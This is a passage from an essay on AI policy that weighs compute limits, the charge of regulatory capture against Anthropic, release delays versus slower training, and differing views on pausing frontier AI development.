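Governments could also limit the growth of computing power itself, which would leave fewer idle chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Task length would double every eight months instead of every four, so in a year it would grow to 2.8 times its starting value instead of eight times. The paper assumes that improving algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. METR's finding that growth in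 training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that such a limit might achieve less now.

### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Sacks answered, "go ahead". In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier", so they could slow progress without permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption, or evaluators to police competitors that were not at the frontier. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would take that as proof of "another bid for regulatory capture".

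A month earlier, Sacks had attacked the idea of a standards body that tests models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected models to wait in a similar queue, perhaps for years, while China moved ahead.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Townhall's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

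Critics also question the independence of the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

Sacks is probably right that rules would cost small companies proportionately more, and a queue is a real danger if the testing body has too few staff. A deadline could prevent long waits, for instance by letting a developer release its model if officials had not finished testing it after 30 days. But an understaffed body would then let through models it had not properly tested.

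His "go ahead" is less convincing. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together, this would delay the frontier only by their lead over the next company. That lead was small or nonexistent in at least one dangerous skill, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra at exploiting software flaws.

The usual answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small companies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But a small company's model can also be dangerous. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. If the cost of building a dangerous ability fell at the same rate, one that costs $1 billion today would cost $100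 million next year and $1 million in three years.

A threshold based on size or spending would soon miss small, cheap models with dangerous abilities. If the threshold is based on ability, more and more small companies will reach it and have to pay for audits. Hanson uses this as an argument against regulation, because he expects the rules to spread until they cover most software. One could equally conclude that a slowdown at the frontier is useful mainly in the first year or two, before a dangerous ability becomes cheap. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that governments have some leverage while the most advanced AI still needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain.

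A testing law could help Anthropic and also prevent an attack on a hospital, so Sacks's suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether the rules would work. Lawmakers can reduce the benefit to incumbents by paying for the tests with public money or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

### Slower release or slower training

Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but it also leaves outsiders with older models to study. Suppose developers normally use a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months. The developers' newest model can then handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the one that university researchers can test. If a rule extends the three months to six, the ratio rises to about 2.8.

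If companies delayed releases but kept developing models, independent researchers would learn about dangerous behaviour later, and lawmakers would base their decisions on models that the companies had already surpassed. The delay could also undermine an agreement to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cheating becomes more attractive when a new capability takes longer to become visible. Developers could reduce both problems by giving outside researchers access before release, though an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement cannot replace hundreds of researchers who can publish freely.

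Slower training does not widen that gap, and it is the only kind of delay that gives safety researchers more time before a more capable model exists. But it delays the benefits for everyone, and according to ChinaTalk's analysis, it reduces the United States' lead more than a later release would. A government mainly worried about hackers therefore has good reason to ask for a later release, while one that fears losing control of AI would have to ask for slower training.

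### Disagreements about facts and about values

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about facts. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and asks for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

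Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. Better evidence about how far away the danger is could settle much of this dispute.

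Evidence would not settle how bad it would be to lose to a rival. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can still disagree about whether to take it if they differ on how bad losing would be, which is e in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

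People also disagree about who should decide. Sacks would leave the pace to the companies, whereas Amodei says society must have a say in how people use the technology.

Amodei could help separate practical objections to a pause from disagreement about acceptable risk by answering thezvi's question about an indefinite pause that included China. If he would support one, his objection to a pause is mainly practical. Otherwise, he would have to explain how much risk he thinks the benefits of AI are worth.
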